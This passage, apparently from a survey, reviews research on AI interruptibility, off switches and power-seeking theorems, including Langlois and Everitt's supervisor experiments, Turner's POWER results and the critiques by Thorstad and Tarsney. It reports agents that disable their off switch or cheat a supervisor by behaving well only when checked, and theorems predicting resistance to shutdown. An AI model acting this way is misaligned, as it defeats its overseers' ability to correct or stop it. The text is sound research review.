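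Whether an agent has a reason to do either depends on the objective that its algorithm satisfies once learning has finished. One possible objective is reward maximisation, in which the algorithm tries whole policies and keeps those that earn the most. The other three satisfy an equation of the form

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[Q(s′, a′)]

and differ in the next action a′. In an ordinary MDP, all four objectives lead to optimal policies. In a MAMDP they come apart.

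| Objective | Next action a′ in the equation | Reason to change the state? | Reason to change the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | No equation, only total reward | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | The best available action | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | The action that the agent's policy chooses | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | The action actually executed | Yes | No |

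P_A does not appear in the equations for Bellman optimality and virtual policy value, so their solutions are the best policies for a world without overrides. In causal influence diagram terms, the agent has no response incentive on P_A. With empirical policy value, the agent accounts for future overrides but assumes that its current choice will be carried out. It may therefore avoid states where overrides occur, but it will not change a choice to keep that choice from being overridden.

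Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning satisfies Bellman optimality in the long run and that "Virtual Sarsa", their general form of Safe Sarsa, satisfies virtual policy value. Both results require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. "Empirical Sarsa", the ordinary form of Sarsa, satisfies empirical policy value if a solution exists, but one does not always exist.

In their counterexample, one action ends the episode with a reward of 2, another ends it with −2, and a third gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. If the policy picks the third action with probability 1, an override replaces it with the one worth −2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the third action is then worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the agent should avoid it. But if the policy picks the third action with any lower probability, no override occurs and that action is worth more than 2, so the agent should always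 pick it. Therefore, no policy always picks the action with the highest value under that policy.

### Which agents cheat their supervisor

The experiments compared four algorithms, including an evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES that represented reward maximisation. In the environment Langlois and Everitt designed for the experiments, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but gets the other one 10% of the time. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent can act on the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

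Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment. The last two columns show the results on the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, slightly modified. (For these, the main text reports 15 runs of 100 million steps, and the appendix 10 runs of 10 million.)

| Algorithm | Behaviour with the supervisor | Average reward | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
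|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Picks the real task, exploits in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Picks the real task, exploits in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Picks the simulation, exploits in both | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Picks the real task, exploits only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An honest agent that picked the real task and completed whichever task it got would average 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well in simulation and cheating in reality. It tried many policies and this one earned the most, though nobody trained it to deceive. Langlois and Everitt compare its behavior to a "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for an AI cooperating until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because these algorithms are caught repeatedly,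 which reveals the flaw in the reward function.

The results contradict the explanation based on on-policy and off-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa learns on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy are also on-policy, yet they treated the supervisor differently from Virtual Sarsa and from each other. What predicts the behaviour is the objective, and in particular whether the algorithm values the next action as chosen or as executed. (Virtual Sarsa's result on the off switch was less stable than the table suggests. Individual runs fluctuated between strategies, probably because of a fixed learning rate.)

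A further test, in the appendix, used an override that tends to do the opposite of what the policy prefers. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, behaved differently from the other four algorithms and scored lowest, at −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work. This gap is significant because policy-gradient methods have since become the usual way to train language models with reinforcement learning.

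No algorithm passed both gridworld tests. An agent that ignores overrides leaves its off switch alone, but for the same reason it does not protect itself from damage. Q-learning learns as if neither an interruption nor the loss of control after drinking whisky will happen again. A designer can sometimes get both behaviours by choosing what to record. If the log records the action that the drunk agent intended, Q-learning treats the random movement as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. The designer has to decide in advance which overrides the agent should accept and which it should try to avoid. The method also works only for overrides that depend on what the policy would do in the current state, so it would not work with a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

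### Ignoring interruptions and leaving the switch alone

The theorems on Q-learning establish that interruptions during training leave the learned policy unchanged. They do not establish that an agent which understands its off switch, and can foresee someone using it, gains nothing by disabling it, though the two claims are easy to confuse. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, likewise defines the problem as ensuring that an agent does not learn from an interruption to avoid later ones. An agent could meet that standard and still work out from a description of its switch that it would be better off without one.

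The second claim depends on how shutdown enters the agent's calculations. If people stop the warehouse robot by removing its battery, they impose no action that it could record, and the trip ends without a reward. The value of carrying a box then falls to 0.5, and a Q-learning robot would give up 0.1 of reward to prevent the shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) makes a related distinction between forcing an agent to take a particular action and moving it to a shutdown state, and adds that the difference matters for training but not for judging a finished policy.

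Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, consider switches that cut off an agent's reward. They point out that simply pausing learning after a press does not help, because the interruption still limits what the agent can earn in that trial. They propose instead moving the agent into a virtual world when a human takes over, so that it wrongly believes it is still acting and collecting reward. The method presumably requires a simulation that the agent cannot distinguish from the real world.

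Planning agents can also ignore interruptions if their models leave the interruptions out. Orseau and Armstrong proved this for an idealised agent that considers every deterministic computable environment, follows the best plan for the first model on its list that fits its experience, and sometimes explores at random. With a little more exploration, this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. AIXI does not qualify, because it explores too little to guarantee optimal behaviour in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong offered the result as a counterexample to the argument that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. The counterexample holds only because interruptions act on the agent's policy and never appear in the world it models, much as in Holtman's edited planning world.

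The result is different when the model includes shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has a proposition about planners that maximise a single stream of reward. In the environments it covers, a planner can shut down and receive a reward of 0 from then on, or tamper with its reward so that it always exceeds twice the normal maximum. Some catastrophes also mistakenly earn positive reward. No reward function makes such a planner meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of this kind.

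### Extensions from 2022 to 2026

The warning in *Discovering Agents* about mechanisms that adapt also applies to the diagrams behind Langlois and Everitt's 2021 paper, which Kenton and colleagues list among the affected applications. The warning would apply, for example, if a supervisor revised the rules for stepping in after watching how the agent responds.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models from 2025 a text version of the off-switch gridworld without explaining the goal or the rewards. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden safety measure, close to the maximum. But its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it must have picked the object up. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored −17.77 and −45.92. Pressing the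 button lowers the score by only 4, so these two models must mostly have failed to reach the goal. None of these three scores shows how a model would treat an off switch that it understood.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the modified-action model to drones that have incomplete information and rely on a learned memory of past observations. A remote pilot or a collision-avoidance system may take control of the drone for a few seconds and then hand it back. In simulations of the same missions with and without an override, overrides made information about the task harder to recover from the drone's memory and raised the risk of a collision after the drone regained control.

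In their solution, the drone receives a signal that its last action was replaced, along with the action it had proposed. The best of three designs reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse. During training, the part of the system that chooses actions does not learn from steps it did not control, which resembles the discarding of experience that El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed. The part that estimates future reward still learns from those steps. Overrides came at random times in training, so the drone had nothing to gain by trying to avoid them. If they had depended on where it flew, it could have learned to avoid places where a pilot was likely to take over.

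By 2026 "interruptibility" also had a broader meaning. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls for doing so. Under this guidance, developers should build the controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, and whoever runs the execution environment is responsible for undoing the agent's effects when necessary.

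## Theorems on power-seeking and shutdown avoidance, 2019 to 2022

In the off-switch gridworld, some agents disabled their switch to collect the 50 points at the goal. With other rewards, they might not have gained from the detour to the button. Omohundro's 2008 argument applied more generally, to agents with almost any objective. Nick Bostrom later named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, whatever their final goals, because those means serve so many goals. Sceptics replied that the thesis wrongly attributes human instincts to machines.

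In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of the dispute by proof. They fixed an environment and asked what optimal policies look like across all possible reward functions. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, their agent knows its reward function exactly, and only the person predicting its behaviour is uncertain. The first version of the paper assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 dropped this assumption and contains the theorems that critics have mostly discussed.

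### A small environment and a measure of power

The paper's main example is a Markov decision process with eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or move to a terminal state. It can never leave the terminal state or come back from either room. Each room has an entrance, an upper state and a lower state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in the upper or lower state forever or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower state, but from the upper state it has to return to the lower one at the next step.

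Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a single reward function R, the optimal value V*(s) is the most discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards. They average this over many reward functions, with two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. R(s) is subtracted because the agent has no control over the reward for its current state. The factor in front turns a discounted total into a kind of average per step, so an agent sure of a reward of 1 at every later step has a POWER of 1.

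Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

- At the terminal state, the agent has only one future, and its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2.
- At the lower right state, the agent can spend every later step in whichever of the two states has the higher reward. The larger of two draws averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3.
- At the lower left state, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

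The last formula is a weighted average over pairs of steps. On one step the agent collects the larger of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. On the next it collects the reward of the lower state, which averages 1/2, because it either has to return there or has chosen to stay. The result is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, where only the next step matters, and falls to 7/12 (about 0.58) as γ approaches 1.

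An action seeks POWER, compared with another, if it leads to states with at least as much POWER on average. This comparison depends on the distribution over reward functions. For example, if the only reward function in the distribution rewards the terminal state and nothing else, the terminal state has the most POWER. For general results, Turner and colleagues needed a definition of "most reward functions" that did not depend on choosing a distribution.

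### Reshuffling the rewards

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by permuting its rewards among the states. One action is said to be better than another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, the first action is better under at least as many reward functions as the second is. Reward functions under which the two actions tie are not counted. The same definition applies to probability distributions over reward functions, whose orbits also come from permuting the states.

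For example, suppose that an agent can end up shut down, in a workshop or at a charging dock, and that one of these outcomes has a reward of 1 and the others 0. There are three ways to assign the rewards. Avoiding shutdown is optimal in two of them, and shutting down is optimal in one. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, there are six assignments, and avoiding shutdown is optimal in four and shutting down in two. If two outcomes have a reward of 1 and one has 0, avoiding shutdown is better in one of the three assignments, and the two options tie in the others. Shutting down is optimal for some members of the orbit, but no choice of rewards makes it optimal for more members than avoiding shutdown.

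When every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the orbit has only one member. The claim about most members of the orbit then becomes a claim about probability under that one distribution. In the eight-state example with uniform draws, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward should go right in about 47% of cases, go left in 29% and enter the terminal state in 24%.

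To compare going left with going right, the proof swaps the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right. Any reward function that made going left strictly better now makes going right strictly better, because the right-hand room allows everything that the left-hand room does. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so the functions that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right.

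Right beats left in these votes, and left beats the terminal state, but it does not follow that right beats the terminal state, because different members of the orbit may make up the two majorities. In general, three options can beat one another in a circle, as candidates sometimes do in elections.

### From more options to avoiding shutdown

Proposition 6.9 states the result for any two actions available in the same state. Call the discounted time that a policy spends in each state a future. Suppose that some exchange of pairs of states turns every future available after the second action into one available after the first. Then, at every discount rate:

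- The first action leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions, provided that the agent cannot return to its current state after taking the second.
- The first action is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them, or an equivalent action.

The reverse statements fail if the first action allows an additional future that is uniquely best for some reward function. In the example, that future is going right and staying in the upper state.

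Exact copies of this kind are rare outside small examples. Theorem 6.13 is easier to apply because it covers agents that maximise average reward, for which only the long-run pattern they settle into matters, not how they reach it. The theorem compares two sets of these patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, and neither shares any state with the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best, then for most distributions the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal pattern.

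Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single resting state, where the agent can stay forever. If the agent could also rest in another state, then for most distributions, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the first state. If there is a third resting state, the reverse does not hold.

The corollary concerns where agents end up, so it takes one more step to reach a conclusion about shutdown. A robot that idles in the middle of a room is in a resting state. By the corollary, it tends not to stay on that spot forever, but it may cross the spot many times. However, models often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent cannot leave once it enters. An agent that tends to end up elsewhere must therefore tend never to enter it.

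Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, using the game's rules but not its score. In one position, going left means immediate death, while other directions leave thousands of possible endings open. Surviving the move is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the usual score. The player may still die later, since a later death leaves a different final screen and counts as a different ending.

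The model represents shutdown as a place where the agent may go, and includes no human or button, so the theorems bear on resistance only if the agent's own actions help to decide whether it is shut down. On that assumption, Turner and colleagues infer that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The results for average reward carry over only in part to agents that discount the future slightly. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left open whether the results about optimal actions also still hold when γ is close enough to 1.

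### Why optimality is not needed

Learned policies are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the counting argument does not require optimality. They reduced Pac-Man to three endings: the ghost, a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, two for each value of the ghost. The table shows the player's chance of escaping the ghost under several decision rules.

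| Decision rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best ending | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose the worst ending | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Favour better endings exponentially (Boltzmann rule) | 0.007 | 0.993 | over 0.999 |
| Choose at random among endings worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Choose at random among all endings | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Under none of these rules does the ghost win the vote. (The original caption reports a two-thirds majority for survival under the rule with a threshold of 3 as well, but the figures show ties in four of the six orders.)

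The rules are all retargetable. Suppose a rule takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The rule is retargetable from A to B if a single reshuffle of the parameter always turns a preference for A into a preference for B. Then, among the reshuffled versions of any parameter, at least as many favor B as favor A. If n different reshuffles do this and never produce the same parameter twice, at least n times as many versions favor B. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because the ghost's value can be swapped with that of either fruit. This result settled the earlier paper's question of whether having more options makes the tendency stronger. If going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, in the sense of containing 500 copies of them, at least 500 times as many versions favor going right.

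Any decision rule based only on the expected utilities of the available options is retargetable, as long as one set of options contains copies of the other and the reshuffles leave the full set of options unchanged. A rule that always chooses the ghost, whatever the parameter, is not retargetable.

The theorem is based on counting outcomes, so an agent can "seek" an outcome in this sense without any motive. In the last row of the table, a player who picks an ending by rolling a die escapes the ghost two times in three without caring about survival.

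It also matters whether the parameter can redirect the agent towards particular actions or particular outcomes. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player explores deadly rooms in search of treasure, starting with five possible actions. A rule that rewards first moves for their own sake favours something other than "down" by four to one. If every move except "down" were fatal, this tendency would kill the player. A rule that rewards later outcomes would usually choose "down" there, because surviving keeps more outcomes within reach. Turner and Tadepalli think retargetability over actions is less of a concern, but also less useful in practice.

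They then ask whether the player leaves the first room within 1,000 steps when its reward depends only on the final screen. The player can see far more screens outside the room than inside it, because it can collect different items and reach different places. A perfect planner would therefore leave the room for most reward functions.

How far a change in reward can redirect a learning algorithm depends on how well the algorithm explores. Suppose the reward is the sum of fixed positive values for the items the player holds at the end. DQN, an early deep-learning version of Q-learning, never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of values can make it train a player that leaves. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms could fetch a sword as well as the key in the first room. If it trains a player that stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and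 swapping the two values would make it train a player that leaves to get the sword. Go-Explore, an algorithm built for games with rare rewards, can probably explore the whole level, so changing the values could redirect it to many more outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train a system for any task they choose. By this reasoning, the agents of 2022 had reason to keep themselves running but were harmless because they could not yet carry out plans to do so. To apply the argument to real systems, Turner and Tadepalli must also assume that changing the reward changes the goals a trained agent pursues, which they label speculation. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later extended the argument to learned goals.

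### Votes and probabilities

Counting over an orbit gives equal weight to every way of placing the rewards, but designers do not place rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that, with no other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under the conditions of the theorems, but that in practice designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Even then, they write, it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

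How hard it is to design an agent that shuts down depends on what else the designer wants. In the example with three resting places, a designer who wants only shutdown can put the reward on shutdown. The shutdown problem is harder because the agent must do useful work until someone tells it to shut down, and then shut down. Counting the reward functions that favor each option does not measure that difficulty.

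Turner has argued that simple reward functions cannot all be safe. Adding an instruction to swap some states can turn a program that computes a reward function favouring shutdown into one that computes a reward function favouring shutdown avoidance. The new program is only slightly longer. If the instruction takes ten bits, and each extra bit halves a function's prior probability, the new function is about a thousandth as probable as the old one. This is enough to establish Turner's point, but it is a very weak estimate of risk. Turner expected the true figure to be much higher because many other swaps would also work.

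The 2021 theorems also require the environment to have a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. Irregular randomness in an environment can eliminate the copies that Theorem 6.13 needs. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold more widely. The central theorem of 2022 does not assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli did not see how to apply it to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

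POWER can mislead because it counts every option open to an agent, including those the agent could never find. Somebody buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning number, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an example with five possible final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding the one right action among an astronomically large number. They propose a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows about, so that an agent's POWER grows as it learns.

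The definitions also don't imply that optimal agents seek POWER. In another of their examples, going north gives access to three resting states and has a POWER of 3/4 with uniform rewards. Going north-east gives access to only two of those states and has a POWER of 2/3. But going north is optimal only a third of the time, because it is the longer route to the two states that both directions reach. The theorems avoid such cases by requiring that the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment. Irreversible choices, such as shutdown, often have this form.

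Turner later came to see a more basic problem. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the online post that had explained the theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. The theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In training, rewards shape how a network behaves by adjusting its parameters, but the resulting agent need not be trying to obtain reward. The 2022 paper makes the same point in a footnote, and Turner wrote in the note that the paper treats rewards more realistically. By 2024, Turner had also withdrawn some of the wider speculation that had accompanied the theorems, but still described the technical explanations as correct.

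This concession limits what the 2021 theorems can show about any trained system. It affects the 2022 theorem less, because that theorem applies to whatever parameter steers a system's choices, including a goal that training happened to produce. One would still have to show that the parameter can vary as the theorem requires.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

An agent might avoid shutdown without doing any other harm. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

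The philosopher David Thorstad centred his critique on this gap, first in a 2024 working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and then in a longer article, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The article separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

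On this reading, the theorems support the wrong part of the argument. A tendency to avoid shutdown explains why people could not easily stop an agent that already wants to disempower humanity, but not why the agent would want that. An agent can seek POWER in the formal sense to save the whales. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with.

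This objection seems correct about catastrophe, but it matters less for the shutdown problem. An agent that ignores its off switch in order to save the whales fails the requirement that Soares and colleagues set, no matter how harmless its goal is.

Thorstad also objects to how states are counted. He replaces the terminal state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. Each state is some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain copies of both rooms, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Defenders of the argument could accept this, but then they could easily remedy the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them alike. In that case, little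 follows from the fact that shutdown is only one state among many.

The remedy would not satisfy anyone who wanted the agent to do work, because an agent that left for Dreamland at the first opportunity would be as useless as one that pressed its own off switch, a behaviour Soares and colleagues also ruled out. But the reply about similar states does expose a weakness. The result depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states, and no division is naturally the right one. The treasure values in *Montezuma's Revenge* suggest a partial answer. If rewards depend on a few features, such as the items a player holds, then a million states with the same features all get the same reward and cannot outweigh one state with different features. The modeller then has to defend the choice of features, since most of the argument's force comes from it.

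Thorstad's last objection is that reshuffled values have no influence on what an agent does. An agent that values shutdown at 3, each of the two further states on the left at 2 and each of the two on the right at 1 will shut down. Swapping the 3 with one of the other values would make it go elsewhere, but the agent acts on the values it has. How it would act under reshuffled values matters only if it could easily have ended up with those values instead.

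Even if most ways of reassigning values to outcomes favour an action, an agent that learns its values may not be likely to take it. Thorstad gives the example of a person who can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the values would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that a decent person is decent only by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of reassignments that favour crime, but makes crime hardly any more likely. He argues that a superintelligent agent with imperfect training could likewise conclude quite reliably that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

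The objection succeeds against anyone who reads the votes as probabilities. Turner and colleagues don't read them that way, though readers could get that impression from their title. Thorstad's evidence is thin on the separate question of whether training reliably produces good values. He relies mostly on the good moral understanding that language models show in conversation. For example, GPT-4o gave a sensible answer when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. Such an answer shows that a model knows what people would object to, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do if it had the power to act.

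### Power as a range of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) agrees with Thorstad that the existing theorems give only limited support to the general thesis, and tries to establish what is true in it. His agents make a finite series of choices and maximise the expected utility of the final outcome, so their goals need not be sums of rewards over time. An agent's power consists of the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it can bring about. Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random under three conditions: no outcome gets special treatment, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

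He then compares two positions, one of which offers more power in one of four senses.

| How the more powerful position compares | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery that the other does, and more | Chooses it more often than not |
| It extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| It offers every lottery that the other does, and more, once outcomes are relabelled | Chooses it at least half the time |
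| It extends the other's range in every direction, once outcomes are relabelled | Chooses it more often than not |

Survival fits the first row under the slight idealisation that a surviving agent could, by doing nothing, produce the one lottery left to a destroyed agent. Survival then offers everything that destruction does, and usually more. This condition may fail for shutdown, because people react when an agent refuses an order to shut down, so doing nothing afterwards does not lead to the same outcome as obeying.

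Relabelling makes more positions comparable, as it did for Turner and colleagues, but there are still many pairs that no measure can rank. Tarsney proves this with two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any single outcome and faces equal chances of the rest. In the other, it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. Suppose there are ten outcomes. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally content with the other nine gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the others gets 1/9 in the first and 1/4 in the second. Which position offers more useful power depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please, and someone who doesn't know the agent's goals doesn't know which it is.

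Tarsney calls this a mixed result. In everyday conditions, where every choice removes some options and creates others, instrumental convergence may predict little. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive under nearly every goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. He adds that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself. That would remove the certainty in the second row of the table, although if nothing is known about the agent, he sees no reason to expect such dislike more often than its opposite.

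An agent can have even absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the order. When agents want different things and will not yield, one can be sure of getting an outcome only if the others cannot prevent it. A person with a working off switch can prevent many outcomes, so an agent with conflicting goals would gain power by disabling the switch. Tarsney leaves it to future work to identify formally when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal, which the 2021 paper had also left open.

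## How much attention the work received, and why

Formal work on shutdown received uneven attention. Philosophers were still writing long replies to the power-seeking theorems in 2026. Holtman's proofs about stop buttons date from the same years as the theorems, but some forum readers who later returned to them called them "Holtman's neglected result". Max Harms, who wants to train agents with corrigibility as their only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time.

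### A very small field

The main machine-learning conferences accepted very little safety research of any kind in these years. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts.

| Year | AI safety papers | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 3 |
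| 2020 | 26 | 7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 15 |
| 2024 | 370 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 61 |

The three conferences accepted 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022. Only 31 of these were from 2021, and they may include the power-seeking paper that Turner and colleagues presented at NeurIPS that year. Over the whole period to 2026, the count includes 27 papers on agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents), 457 on alignment training and 657 on interpretability. It has no category for shutdown, so some formal papers on the topic may be listed under other categories. It also excludes preprints, blog posts and other conferences, where much of the shutdown work appeared.

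Riedel and Deibel compiled a broader bibliography of safety research for donors in 2020. They found 92 technical papers from 2019 and 82 from 2020, along with 125 blog posts and similar pieces from 2019 and 161 from 2020. They could not explain the fall in papers, and they described their selection of posts as haphazard.

Riedel and Deibel's database also has citation counts for nearly every item that could have one. But the counts don't include the dates of the citations, so they cannot show whether interest in a paper rose or faded. Riedel and Deibel warn that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and that borderline topics with wider audiences, such as autonomous vehicles, can dominate the rankings. The same caution applies to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, which reports an average of 33 citations per safety article,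 against 16 for AI as a whole. Safety as a subject evidently did not put readers off, but a few famous papers can produce an average like this, and it reveals little about the attention paid to formal work on shutdown.

### Which papers reached an audience

Some of the formal work did well by ordinary academic standards. NeurIPS published both power-seeking papers, in 2021 and 2022. AAAI, a large general conference on AI, published *Agent Incentives* and Langlois and Everitt's study of overridden actions in 2021, and the paper on path-specific objectives in 2022. The off-switch game had appeared at IJCAI, another leading conference, in 2017. In 2018, IJCAI published *AGI Safety Literature Review*, in which Everitt, Lea and Hutter collected references for newcomers to what they called an emerging field. Reviewers at leading conferences were willing to accept abstract work on the safety of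 future systems.

Turner's theorems also received attention outside conferences. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, devoted a full episode to Turner that September, when Turner was still a graduate student at Oregon State University. In the 2024 working paper, Thorstad lists the theorems among the academic defences of concern about existential risk, alongside books by Bostrom and Russell. Thorstad cites them to criticise them, which suggests that other people were using them.

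Holtman, by contrast, listed a city, Eindhoven, but no institution on the title page of his first paper on the subject, which stayed a preprint. *Towards AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), an eleven-page version of his work on the input terminal, did appear in the proceedings of a specialist conference on artificial general intelligence, a much smaller venue than NeurIPS.

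Six years after Holtman's first proofs, Hudson (2025) still described the existing literature as lacking the specifications that *Corrigibility Transformation* set out to supply. Hudson may have judged that Holtman's constructions did not qualify, or may not have had them in mind. Either way, Holtman's constructions had not become the standard answer.

### What the reviews picked up

Several people tried to summarise the field each year, and most researchers probably relied on these summaries to some extent. The *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* concentrated on articles that offered conceptual insight and mostly left out those that improved a score on some measure. That rule should have favoured formal work on shutdown.

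An annual review for donors was less favourable to this work, mainly because of how the review was organised. The 2021 edition grouped research by organisation and gave each piece one of 21 subject tags, none of them for corrigibility or shutdown. It described a paper on causal diagrams for games with several players, and a post in which Turner extended the power-seeking argument to agents that do not optimise. But none of the three papers it summarised under DeepMind dealt with incentives, although *Agent Incentives* came out in the period it covered. Research from outside the listed organisations went into a section near the end, where the reviewer apologised for not having had time to read much of it. That section does not include Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning*, which also came out in 2021.

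Work at a well-known laboratory could also be overlooked. *My understanding of what everyone in technical alignment is doing and why*, an overview of research groups, left out the group working on causal incentives, as a reader pointed out. When another reader asked about missing academic groups, one of the overview's writers answered that the omission came from knowing little about what most of those groups were doing, not from malice.

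These omissions are weak evidence that anyone had considered the work and judged it inadequate. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter summarising new alignment papers, probably read as widely as anybody, yet wrote that the 2020 donors' review was a stark demonstration of how much the newsletter did not cover.

### An exchange in early 2021

Early in 2021, Holtman published a post that mapped the many meanings "corrigibility" had taken on. He mentioned in passing that researchers had since developed designs that provably met more of the 2015 requirements, and linked to his own paper as an example. The paper had been public for about a year and a half by then.

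Yudkowsky, who had helped write the 2015 paper, replied that he had only just learned of the new paper and had not yet looked at it. He said he would be very surprised if it did what the abstract claimed, and he advised others not to take such large claims at face value. Turner, who had about half an hour, agreed about the abstract. He read about six pages and spent the rest of the time writing his reply.

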